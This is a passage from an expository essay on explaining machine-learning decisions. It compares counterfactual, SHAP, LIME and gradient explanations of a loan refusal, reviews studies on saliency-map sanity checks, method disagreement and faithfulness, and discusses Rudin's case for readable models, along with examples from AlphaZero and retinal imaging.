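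Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation (the typical distance of a case from the middle value) and adding up the results. They tested several measures on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades. For one student with an earlier grade average of 2.7 and an entrance exam score of 18.3, the program searched for the nearest change that would give an average prediction. Using the sum of squared differences in raw numbers, it produced a grade average of 8.4, far beyond the normal range. With the recommended measure, it did not change the grade average and raised the exam score to 34.9. Measures based on squares tend to spread a change over many inputs, while the recommended one tends to change only a few, which makes the result easier to read.

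The program also has to use only possible values. The law school data recorded race as 0 or 1, but the first searches suggested values such as 0.3 and −1. Once the researchers allowed only 0 and 1, every counterfactual for the Black students in their examples included changing their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions for them depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that the decision doesn't depend on race, because it describes only some of the things the decision depends on. The problem of impossible values is worse for photographs, because the nearest picture that gets a different label often differs from the original by changes too small to see and may not be one that any camera would take.

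A counterfactual of this kind assumes everything else stays the same. Suppose the woman moves to another firm to earn £7,000 more. Her years in the job go back to zero, so her new score is 37 − 10 = 27, one point lower than before. Wachter and colleagues know their method ignores such connections. They argue that an accurate model of how a person's circumstances affect one another would be very hard to build and to explain to applicants. They also argue that simple counterfactuals are useful without one, including to people who want to challenge a decision.

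### Four results for one refusal

The four methods give these results for the woman's debts:

| Method | Result for debts | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | How would her score change if she owed very slightly more or less? |
| LIME | −3.4 points per £1,000 | What straight-line rule best matches the model for applications like hers? |
| SHAP | −7 points | How much of the gap between her score and the average goes to her debts? |
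| Counterfactual | Owe £1,000 less | What is the smallest change that would get her the loan? |

All four results are correct, but someone who saw only the first would probably conclude that her debts had nothing to do with the refusal. With a real network, nobody has the formula to compare these results with. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) doubt that such results reveal much about a complicated model.

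None of the methods provides a reason in the sense that a person does. A loan officer who gives the woman's debts as her reason for refusing a loan means that people with such debts are less likely to repay, and that this is a good ground for refusing. The woman can dispute either claim. The methods' inventors mostly promise less. Lundberg and Lee call an explanation an approximation of the model that people can interpret, and Wachter and colleagues say that a counterfactual describes how a decision depends on outside facts, without describing the model's internal logic. SHAP's −7 shows that the model gives lower scores to people who owe more than £8,000, but not why it should. The figure would be the same if the £8,000 limit were a typing error for £80,000.

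## What can such explanations tell us about the model?

When a bank explains a large network's decision, it has no short formula to check the explanation against, so its staff have to judge the explanation without seeing how the network reached that decision.

People who use these explanations want faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually did. A plausible explanation can be unfaithful. "The network relied on the shadow in the left lung" sounds right for a pneumonia diagnosis, but it is false if the network relied on the metal marker in the corner. Schuster and Boge point out that the most faithful explanation would be a complete description of the model, which is too complex for anyone to follow. Every usable explanation therefore leaves something out, and an engineer looking for a fault needs a more faithful one than a doctor deciding whether to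 follow one output.

Researchers have looked for ways to test explanations of models whose workings are unknown. They can build a model whose workings they know and see whether a method recovers them, though success there may not carry over to a network that nobody understands. They can also remove the inputs that an explanation ranks highest, retrain the model and see how much worse it gets. But this requires access to the model, and *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) notes that people often use explanation methods when they don't have that access. Retraining also produces a different model from the one they wanted to understand.

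### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used a much less demanding test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They asked only whether a heat map depends on the model at all. If it does, the map should change when somebody destroys what the model has learned.

They took a network trained to recognise objects in photographs and replaced its parameters with random numbers, working back from the layers nearest the output in 17 stages until no learned parameters remained. At each stage they made new heat maps of the same pictures and compared them with the originals. They repeated this with smaller networks for handwritten digits and items of clothing. In another test they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained networks until they reproduced more than 95 percent of these meaningless labels. Such a network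 can only have memorised its examples, and it does no better than guessing on new images.

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values at each step back through the network, gave almost the same map no matter how many layers the researchers scrambled. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM, did too.

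Integrated gradients fell in between. After several stages of scrambling, people could still make out the bird in the map. But when the researchers took plus and minus signs into account, the correlation with the original map dropped to zero almost as soon as they had scrambled the top layers. The bird stays visible because the method multiplies gradients by the picture (or by its difference from a comparison picture, usually a black one). In a picture of a handwritten digit, for example, the background is black, so the product there is zero whatever the gradient is, and the shape of the digit shows even if the gradients are pure noise.

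Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without any model or training. Its output looked strikingly similar to some of the heat maps. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird light up will probably conclude that the network was responding to the bird, but the edge detector would draw the same outline even if the network had learned nothing.

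A method that fails these tests can't help engineers find a fault in a network, because it would give them much the same picture of a faulty network and a sound one. Even a method that passes may mislead them, as the plain gradient did when it gave zero for the refused woman's debts.

Later work has narrowed the finding. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task can confound the comparison between a trained and a scrambled network, and reports that guided and plain backpropagation do equally well on tasks designed to avoid this. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) finds that, among the methods it tested, every one that leaves the gradients unchanged as they pass back through the network responds to scrambling. It computed integrated gradients without multiplying by the picture, which fits the explanation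 above. The problem therefore probably lies in particular steps of particular methods, and perhaps partly in the test images, rather than in heat maps in general, but the warning about judging heat maps by eye still applies.

### When two methods disagree

A bank that checks one method by running another may find that they disagree. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. Nearly all of them thought it pointless to compare the numbers directly, because LIME's weights and SHAP's shares are different kinds of quantity. They compared which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction.

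The researchers turned these habits into measurements. The simplest, feature agreement, is the fraction of inputs that two lists of the top k have in common:

|top(A, k) ∩ top(B, k)| / k

Stricter versions count a shared input only if it also has the same rank in both lists, or the same sign, or both.

They then compared six methods on four datasets. One contained seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants. In 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the two methods ranked these facts in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. The top-five lists overlapped more, but that means little because any two lists of five out of seven must share at least three entries, and lists drawn at random share about 3.6 on average.

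Agreement was worse for news articles, where most pairs of methods agreed on the rank of fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. For photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked large patches of a picture similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. But integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the picture, had a correlation of only 0.001 across individual pixels.

Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. For the refused loan, the gradient ranks years in the job first, then income, then debts, while SHAP ranks them in the reverse order. They also give income opposite signs. The gradient's is positive because earning more would raise the woman's score, and SHAP's is negative because she earns less than the average applicant. Anyone choosing between the methods has to decide which question they want answered.

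Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to about 25 people from universities and companies and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. One of the data scientists interviewed earlier had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another, and said that the prediction could be trusted with the first explanation. This is understandable, but it amounts to picking the explanation that makes the model look sensible and then trusting the model because it looks sensible.

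*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes making agreement between explanation methods part of the training objective, so that developers can control how much the methods disagree. This would help a bank avoid conflicting explanations, but the bank still wouldn't know whether the explanations were true.

### When the tests of faithfulness disagree

If methods conflict, the obvious next step is to score each explanation for faithfulness and keep the best. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that the scores conflict too. They compare eight criteria, all of which involve changing some inputs and watching the model's score. Three are enough to show the problem:

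- Infidelity is the average squared gap between the change in score that the explanation's numbers predict and the change that actually happens.
- Sufficiency is how much of the score is lost when only the explanation's top inputs are kept, so lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness is how much of the score is lost when those top inputs are taken away, so higher is better.

Their example is an invented model with four inputs, here called A to D, and a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing A alone lowers the score by 12, and removing B, C or D alone lowers it by 3, 2 or 1. Three competing explanations get these results:

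| Top two inputs in the explanation | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B and C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C and D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation does best on each criterion. The explanation at the top perfectly predicts the effect of each single removal, but A and B alone support a score of only 1.

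Shanklin and colleagues think that these measure different quantities, rather than measuring one quantity well or badly. Someone who lists A and B as the top inputs may mean that the score depended on them, or that they were enough to produce it. She has to say which she means before anyone can check the claim, and the right choice depends on what the list is for.

They illustrate this with the notices in which American lenders tell refused applicants the main reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with a version of SHAP that compares the applicant with an approved one. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit checks add 2.5. SHAP splits the 4 points equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with room for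 two reasons names late payments and credit checks. But correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either of the problems in the notice. If the lender's record of the applicant's credit use is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking inputs by the effect of changing each one alone would work in this case but fail in others. If two faults are present and either is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear in the notice.

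This convincingly explains why the criteria conflict, and it makes the word "faithful" much less useful on a product label. Customers learn very little from a high faithfulness score unless the company names the criterion and defends the choice, since it could have picked the one on which it did best. Whoever supplies the explanations can also manipulate them.

### What does an explanation rule out?

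Even a perfectly faithful explanation can be useless. If the bank tells the woman that the model refused her because it gave her a score of 28, the explanation is true, but she learns nothing from it. Günther and colleagues therefore ask what an explanation adds for someone who already knows the output.

Let F be the set of all models that she considers possible, f the actual model and x₀ her own case. Knowing the output narrows F down to the models that give the same score for her case, and the explanation narrows it further:

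F_predict = { g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) }

F_explain = { g in F_predict : g has the same explanation as f at x₀ }

It isn't enough for the explanation to rule out a few models, because an endless supply of very different ones may remain. Günther and colleagues call it informative only if the remaining set is less complex:

R(F_explain) < R(F_predict)

R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of models can match pure chance. Draw n cases at random and toss a coin for each, recording σ as +1 or −1. Then find the model in the set whose outputs match the coins best, and average the result over many draws:

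R(F) = E[ max over g in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ) ]

If the set contains a matching model for each possible sequence of tosses, we learn nothing about how the real model treats those cases by knowing that it belongs to the set.

Two short formulas show how an explanation can fail to help. Suppose that x is the only input and that the bank lends whenever the score is positive:

f(x) = 1 + x

g(x) = 1 + x − 1000x²

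At x = 0, both models give a score of 1 and have a slope of 1, so an applicant there would get the same decision and the same gradient explanation from either bank. At x = 0.1, the first model gives 1.1 and the second gives −8.9, so the first bank would lend to an applicant there and the second would refuse. The applicant at x = 0 couldn't tell from her explanation which model had scored her.

The general proof for gradients is similar. It starts with the smooth model that best matches the coin tosses and bends it in a tiny region around x₀ until its slope there equals the real model's slope. If the region is small enough, it contains none of the n cases, so the bent model matches the coin tosses just as well as before. The explanation therefore does not reduce the complexity at all.

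Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other methods. One is the anchor, which consists of a rule, such as "income below £32,000 and debts above £8,000", and the share of cases fitting the rule that get the same decision. A decision tree is a model made of yes-or-no questions, and its depth is the largest number of questions used to decide a single case.

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if |
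|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | the slope is limited and can't change quickly |
| Counterfactual | any differentiable function | no smaller change would alter the decision |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the depth is limited |
| Anchor | a decision tree of any depth | the depth is limited, or the rule has no exceptions |

The result for SHAP is the most surprising, because SHAP runs the model on cases far from the one it explains. But the interventional version of SHAP depends only on the model's average score and its scores for cases that share at least one exact input value with the case being explained. If inputs vary on a continuous scale, randomly drawn cases share none, and a deep enough tree can treat them in any way without changing the SHAP values. The same is true of models that add up one curve per input, if the curves can have any number of jumps.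 SHAP then correctly reports how far each curve lies above or below its average for this applicant, but the curves could still take any values for the next applicant.

### What would make explanations informative?

For gradients, the supplier has to limit how fast the slope changes as well as how steep it is, since a slope limited only in steepness could still change immediately next to the case. If the slope changes by at most β for each unit of x, the score at x can differ from the straight-line guess by at most βx²/2. With β = 2, the applicant in the example would know that the score at x = 0.1 lies between 1.09 and 1.11. With β = 2,000, it could lie anywhere from −8.9 to 11.1, so either decision would still be possible.

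Suppliers can also strengthen an explanation of one case by guaranteeing something about all the cases near it. Programs that search for counterfactuals usually can't guarantee that they have found the nearest one. If the bank could show the woman that no change smaller than paying off £1,000 would get her the loan, she would also know that the model refuses every application that differs from hers by less than that. A supplier could also guarantee that a gradient explanation changes only slowly within a stated distance of the case.

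Some evidence from image recognition fits the theory. Günther and colleagues mention that gradient maps of ordinary networks often look like noise, while those of networks trained to resist small changes in the picture often make sense to people.

### How far does the result reach?

Günther and colleagues write mainly about tables of data and consider one explanation at a time. They argue that the negative results also apply to images, because images are lists of numbers too, and to multiple explanations, because a collection of uninformative explanations is still uninformative. They find it hard to imagine that today's methods are suitable for audits or other high-risk uses. Their view is close to that of Cynthia Rudin, who called in 2019 for people to stop using such methods.

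But "not informative" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. Most loan officers would find an anchor useful if it held for 95 percent of the applicants who fit it. It still counts as uninformative under the definition because the best-matching model is picked after the cases have been drawn, and a deep enough tree can make every one of those cases an exception.

Ordinary test results would fail by the same standard, because a counterfactual found by a local search is, like a test result, an input with a known decision. If no number of these is informative about a sufficiently flexible model, then the Anna model's answers on its 2,000 test photographs aren't informative either. Yet those answers do support an estimate of its error rate if the photographs are a fair sample. The theorem concerns what follows for certain when the model could be almost anything, and people often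 have to act without certainty.

It also matters what the woman wants to know. She may only want to know that owing £1,000 less, with everything else the same, would have got her the loan. The bank can confirm this by running the model once more, and it is true however erratically the model behaves on other inputs. Günther and colleagues anticipate the objection that an explanation need only concern one decision. They reply that nobody can judge an explanation method by looking at explanations in isolation, and that the methods themselves work by probing the model at other inputs. That is a good reply to anyone who presents SHAP values as insight into how a model works, but it is less persuasive against the claim about the £1,000.

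Real networks are presumably better behaved than the worst function in the class. Engineers who generalise from an explanation rely on this, usually without saying so. How well behaved a network has to be is an open question. Günther and colleagues can show whether an explanation carries any information, but not yet how much. They note that even networks with a limit on how fast their slopes change can be complex enough to classify images accurately.

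Schuster and Boge take a more practical approach, borrowed from how scientists check experiments. They quote the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote that "truth is the intersection of independent lies", and would trust an explanation more if different methods gave the same result and if each method gave consistent results when applied to related cases.

Methods that agree may not be independent. In the experiments of Krishna and colleagues on tables of data, plain gradients and SmoothGrad consistently agreed with each other, but SmoothGrad is an average of gradients, so a fault in one is likely to be a fault in both. Consistent explanations can also be uninformative. An edge detector gives nearly the same picture for every slight variation of a photograph, but the picture contains no information about the network. Anyone who uses these criteria should therefore first scramble the network's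 parameters and see whether the explanations change, to rule out methods that are stable only because they ignore the model.

### What the methods can and cannot supply

People can use post-hoc explanations for some fairly modest purposes:

- Engineers can get hints for debugging. If a heat map lights up around a chest tube, they can edit out the tube and see whether the output changes.
- They can measure how sensitive a score is to tiny changes in one particular case.
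- An auditor can prove that an input matters, as Wachter and colleagues did for race in the law school data.
- A bank can check a specific statement, such as the one about £1,000, before sending it to an applicant.

They can't get the following from the explanations alone:

- An auditor can't prove that an input never matters.
- An applicant can't infer how the model treats people slightly different from her, unless the bank vouches for a whole region around her case.
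- Nobody can extract the single correct ranking of reasons when inputs work together, because the ranking depends on what the person giving it means by a reason.
- A doctor can't tell whether the output is right.

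## Can the unstated rule be put into words after all?

Engineers often turn to post-hoc explanations because they assume that no readable model could do the task. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that this assumption is usually wrong and has kept many researchers from trying to build readable models. If she is right, some rules seem impossible to put into words only because nobody has looked for them. Where no readable model works, people may still learn something from an opaque one that does the task well.

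### Why not just explain the black box?

Rudin argues that if an explanation matched a model in every case, it would be the same as the model, and nobody would need the original. Any separate explanation is therefore wrong in some cases, and its users don't know which ones. If an explanation agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, she says, people can't trust it, and therefore can't trust the model either.

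But people sensibly rely on plenty of things that are right 90 percent of the time, and the bank's statement about the £1,000 can be true without describing the whole model. Rudin's stronger point is that an explanation can match a model's outputs and still be wrong about what produced them. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts have used in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple formula that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that the tool depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in these records, so Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS uses only those and that race stood in for them in the formula.

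She also has practical objections. A judge has to combine the score with facts that are not in the database, which is hard without knowing what the score already includes. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. It also needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks enter 1 percent of them wrongly, the chance of at least one mistake on a form is

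1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73

COMPAS is an odd example of an opaque model, though. Based on its documentation, Rudin thinks people could probably understand it if the company published it, so the obstacle is secrecy. Her objection to COMPAS is therefore partly an argument for publishing the model.

### Three rules for predicting an arrest

Rudin compares COMPAS with a model that fits in a few lines. It predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

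1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

It looks like something a probation officer might have scribbled down, but a program called CORELS learned it from records in Broward County, Florida. CORELS searches for the list that minimises

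share of training cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if doing so removes at least one percentage point of error. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, so the designers proved theorems that let the program dismiss huge numbers of them at once. The simplest argument uses only a list's length. If the best list so far has three rules and gets 33 percent of cases wrong, its total is 0.36. A list with 36 or more rules can't beat that even if it makes no mistakes, because its penalty for length alone is at least 0.36. For the Broward County data, CORELS found the best possible list in under a minute.

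On those data, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of both kinds of mistake. This shows that a court in Broward County would have gained little or no accuracy from the other hundred-odd pieces of information. Both could still be poor at predicting arrests, and arrests may not be a fair measure of crime.

Anyone can also read the list and object to it. A man of 19 with no record gets a prediction of arrest because of his age and sex. A woman of 20 with three prior offences does not, but she will get one on her 21st birthday, even if she has not offended again. A defence lawyer could find these results in about a minute, and they would be hard to justify in court, though COMPAS may contain rules just as strange.

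The list is a rule for the same task, not a record of what experienced judges know, and it might work quite differently from a judge's intuition. That hardly matters to someone who wants to check or dispute a prediction, because the rule they can read is the one that produced it.

Rule lists are crude because they give only a yes or a no. Doctors have long used point scores instead, and another program, RiskSLIM, can learn such scores from data. One of its scores for predicting arrest within three years has five yes-or-no questions about age and past arrests, each worth plus or minus one point. A total of 1 means a risk of 50 percent, and a total of 4 means 95.3 percent.

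### Adding up curves

An additive model, which adds up one curve per input as the pneumonia model did, can be more precise and still readable. The formula used to refuse the woman her loan is an additive model too. Its curves for income and years in the job are straight lines, and its curve for debts is flat except for a drop of ten points at £8,000. Curves learned from data can take almost any shape.

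*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) describes how a popular version from Microsoft, the Explainable Boosting Machine, learns its curves. All the curves start flat. The program first fits a small decision tree to the remaining errors using only one input, say income, and uses the tree to adjust the income curve. It does the same for years in the job and then for debts, and repeats this cycle for many rounds. Because each step uses one input, this stage produces one graph per input. The program then adds graphs for a few pairs of inputs that matter together, and averages the results of several runs on different samples of the data.

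The software's makers compared it with logistic regression and with two kinds of opaque model that combine many decision trees. These are the AUCs, where AUC is again the chance that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one:

| Task | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost | Explainable Boosting Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 0.907 | 0.903 | 0.927 | 0.928 |
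| Heart disease | 0.895 | 0.890 | 0.851 | 0.898 |
| Card fraud | 0.979 | 0.950 | 0.981 | 0.981 |

Software makers may choose tasks that suit their software. Liyanage and Thayasivam ran the readable model themselves and got similar figures (0.929, 0.887 and 0.983), but they did not rerun the opaque models.

They also found that sex was the fourth most important input in the income model. They searched for settings that would reduce the difference between the shares of men and women predicted to have a high income. With those settings, sex dropped to tenth in importance, and the AUC hardly changed. Someone who suspects that the model is now using another input, such as marital status, as a proxy for sex can look at the graph for that input.

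The card fraud data illustrate a limit of the method. The columns are anonymous, so although the model's graphs are readable, they can show only that the risk of fraud rises with some unnamed quantity.

### What does readability cost?

In 2016 DARPA, a research agency of the US military, illustrated its call for research on explainable AI with a chart in which the more explainable methods were less accurate. Rudin points out that the chart was not based on data. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed set of data. The team gained much more by reading the results, finding faults in the data and correcting them. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest to build a black box and explain it. Her team entered a readable additive model instead and won a prize. She reports that the readable models were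 as accurate as the opaque ones.

Rudin also has a theory of why this should happen often. She uses the term "Rashomon set" for all the models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. When data are limited, many different models fit them about equally well, and a set that large and varied probably includes a simple model. She presents this as likely and doesn't claim to have proved it for every domain.

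The argument seems to fit re-arrest well. Whether a man is arrested again depends on who he meets and where the police patrol, and none of that is in his file. Every model soon reaches the limit of what can be predicted from the file, and even a short list can reach it. But a clear photograph of Anna contains nearly everything needed to recognise her, so more elaborate models can keep improving, and there is less reason to expect a simple one to be among the best.

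A readable model can also take more work to build. Rudin admits that finding a good one is often a hard computing problem and requires people who know the subject. She thinks this effort is small compared with the harm a flawed model can do in a court or hospital. But a company that sells predictions has little reason to pay for the search, since few customers would buy a licence for three rules they could simply copy down.

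### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

In the more recent *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) found a drawback and reached a different conclusion. They reason that if an explanation describes how a model uses its inputs, people should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it.

To do this with SHAP, they take the values for many past cases. In the loan example, they would sort the applicants into 20 income bands, average the SHAP values for income in each band, and join the averages into a curve. They would do the same for years in the job, while debts would need enough bands to catch the drop at £8,000. To predict a new applicant's score, they would read each curve at her figures and add the results to the average score. For the woman with the refused loan, this gives

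43 − 6 − 2 − 7 = 28

which is exactly her score. It works perfectly here because the bank's formula is additive. If debts counted against only those applicants who had just changed jobs, no sum of separate curves could reproduce it.

They tried this with four kinds of opaque model. As a check, they shuffled the values along each curve, and the rebuilt predictions became worse than always guessing the model's average output. Eight of their real datasets had yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient has diabetes or whether an email is spam. On these, they compared the rebuilt predictors with the opaque models and with models trained directly on the outcomes:

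| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Opaque models (average of four kinds) | 0.917 |
| Additive model trained on the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Linear model trained on the outcomes | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer think this evidence weighs somewhat against Rudin's view. A hospital that uses an opaque model with SHAP keeps the higher accuracy and loses little of what the additive model would have shown.

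The opaque models are more accurate than the readable one. Given 10,000 pairs of one positive and one negative case, they would put about 170 more pairs in the right order. A better readable model might narrow the difference, because this one had no graphs for pairs of inputs.

But their results also support Rudin's argument. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the opaque models' advantage to interactions between inputs, which a sum of separate curves leaves out. The SHAP curves accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in the opaque models' outputs. If the opaque model and the additive one disagree about a patient, the reason may well lie in the other 20 percent. The hospital would then be least able to explain the opaque model in the cases it bought the model for. Selbæk and Hammer say their figures don't settle the debate, because the figures don't measure whether people can audit or contest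 a decision.

Rudin proposes two rules for such cases. The stricter one would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. On the figures above, the black boxes would be allowed, since they are slightly better. The weaker one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. A hospital could then decide whether a gap of 0.017 justified using the black box. The weaker rule seems more useful, because it also covers the many cases where the readable model is almost as good.

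### When the inputs have no names

All these models need someone to have already described the world in terms of inputs such as income, age and prior offences. A credit file contains such inputs before anyone trains a model. Nobody has done the same for the dots of a photograph, or for the thousands of air pressure measurements in a recording of a spoken word. An additive model would have a curve for each dot, but if Anna moved her head an inch, many of the dots would show something else.

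A designer could train a network to detect signs that have names, such as fluid in the lungs, and then combine those signs in a readable model. Doctors could follow how the model combines the signs, but the detection would be as opaque as before. Doctors would also have to know beforehand which signs to name.

Rudin's collaborators tried a different approach for pictures of birds. During training, their network picks out typical parts of its training images, such as the head of one species or the feathers of another. It then compares parts of a new picture with these examples and adds up the similarities for each species. A viewer can see that the network called a bird a clay-coloured sparrow partly because its head resembles a sparrow's head from the training images. The similarities the viewer sees are the ones the network used to reach its answer. Rudin says that such networks are about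 as accurate as the ones they were built from.

This kind of explanation improves on a heat map, which shows only where in the picture the evidence lies. But the network still measures similarity with calculations that nobody can read. It might match two birds' heads because of the light, when a birdwatcher would match them because of their stripes. The brother who says that a woman just looks like Anna gives roughly this kind of explanation.

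### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

If nobody can build a readable model, people can try to learn from the opaque one. Chess is a good place to try because programs play it better than any person. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that many human chess concepts nevertheless corresponded to patterns in the numbers inside its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) then looked for concepts that AlphaZero had learned but people had not.

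AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations, and its network turns each position into a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with ones it rejected. They looked for a list of weights v, most of them zero, such that at every step t

v · z(preferred, t) > v · z(rejected, t)

Each v measures something that is more present when AlphaZero follows its own plan than when it follows a worse one. For plans that avoid something, the researchers reversed the sign. Such a v is a candidate concept, and positions that fit it serve as examples.

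Most candidates were useless, so the researchers tested whether each could be taught to another program. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in the example positions, trained it on some of them and tested it on others. Versions trained on the examples improved much more than versions trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. The researchers also dropped candidates that patterns from grandmasters' games described as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games did.

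They then worked with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
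| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 percent to 47 percent. Their scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

Schut and colleagues fairly call this a proof of concept. With so few puzzles, some of the improvement could be due to luck or to differences in the puzzles' difficulty. The grandmasters may also have learned only that the answers tended to be strange, and so looked for stranger moves. The researchers doubt this, because grandmasters look for unusual ideas anyway. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions would have helped to settle the question. The researchers made that comparison for the program's students but not for the grandmasters.

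The grandmasters also learned without words, improving by seeing examples, much as an apprentice does. Nobody told them what the concepts were, and the method doesn't produce a description of them. If the result holds up, it shows that people can acquire a machine's tacit knowledge without anyone putting it into words.

Individual moves were easier to put into words. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the black king, so White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost. Any club player can follow that explanation, but when the researchers tried to say what this puzzle had in common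 with others for the same concept, they could say little more than that they all involved using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends. They admitted that their descriptions might miss much of the concept.

### What the retina gives away

Chess experts could at least check AlphaZero's ideas by playing them out, but doctors had no idea what to look for in a photograph of the retina to tell whether it came from a man or a woman. Poplin and colleagues presented a network in 2018 that could do this. Yamashita and colleagues looked for features that people could use to do the same. In a letter replying to them, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020), Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues gave the network's AUC as 0.97 and said that nobody had yet replicated the result.

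Others soon built such networks. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained theirs on 175,825 photographs. According to a later review, *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, the network had an AUC of 0.93 and its accuracy was 86.5 percent, but this fell to 78.6 percent on photographs from elsewhere. So the photographs do contain information about sex, but perhaps less than the first figures suggested.

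Finding out what the difference is has been harder. In Korot and colleagues' network, the important region was around the fovea, the centre of the retina, where vision is sharpest. In a network by Munk and colleagues, which the review also describes, it was the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Both regions may contain clues. But a doctor who knows to look at the fovea still doesn't know whether to look at its size, its colour or the vessels around it. Somebody has to propose a specific feature, measure it in new photographs and see whether it differs between men and women. The network helps by showing that the search is worthwhile and roughly where to start.

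Even a clear clue would need testing before doctors acted on it. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes researchers who hope that explanations will reveal unknown medical relationships, and others who warn that plausible mechanisms have often misled doctors. For example, doctors gave patients drugs to prevent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, but the drugs increased deaths from such heartbeats.

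### Does "cannot" mean "has not yet"?

Nobody seems to have counted how often people have found a readable rule for a task they had called impossible to articulate. Selbæk and Hammer's results allow a rough estimate for tables of named facts. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The opaque models improved on that by 0.417 and the additive model by 0.400, or 96 percent as much. If a designer says that nobody can state a good rule for a dataset like these, it is probably because the designer has not fitted one.

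But many of these tasks were never very tacit. Rudin says that people had been writing readable models for her own main examples for decades. Polanyi's examples were recognizing faces and riding bicycles, and nobody has produced a human-readable rule for recognizing faces that works as well as a neural network.

In one sense the network is already a written rule, since anyone could print out its parameters and work through the arithmetic. But nobody has a version short enough to understand. Rudin cites the finding that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once, and a rule for faces may not fit within that limit. So far, studying networks from outside has produced hints about where to look, but no rule that short.

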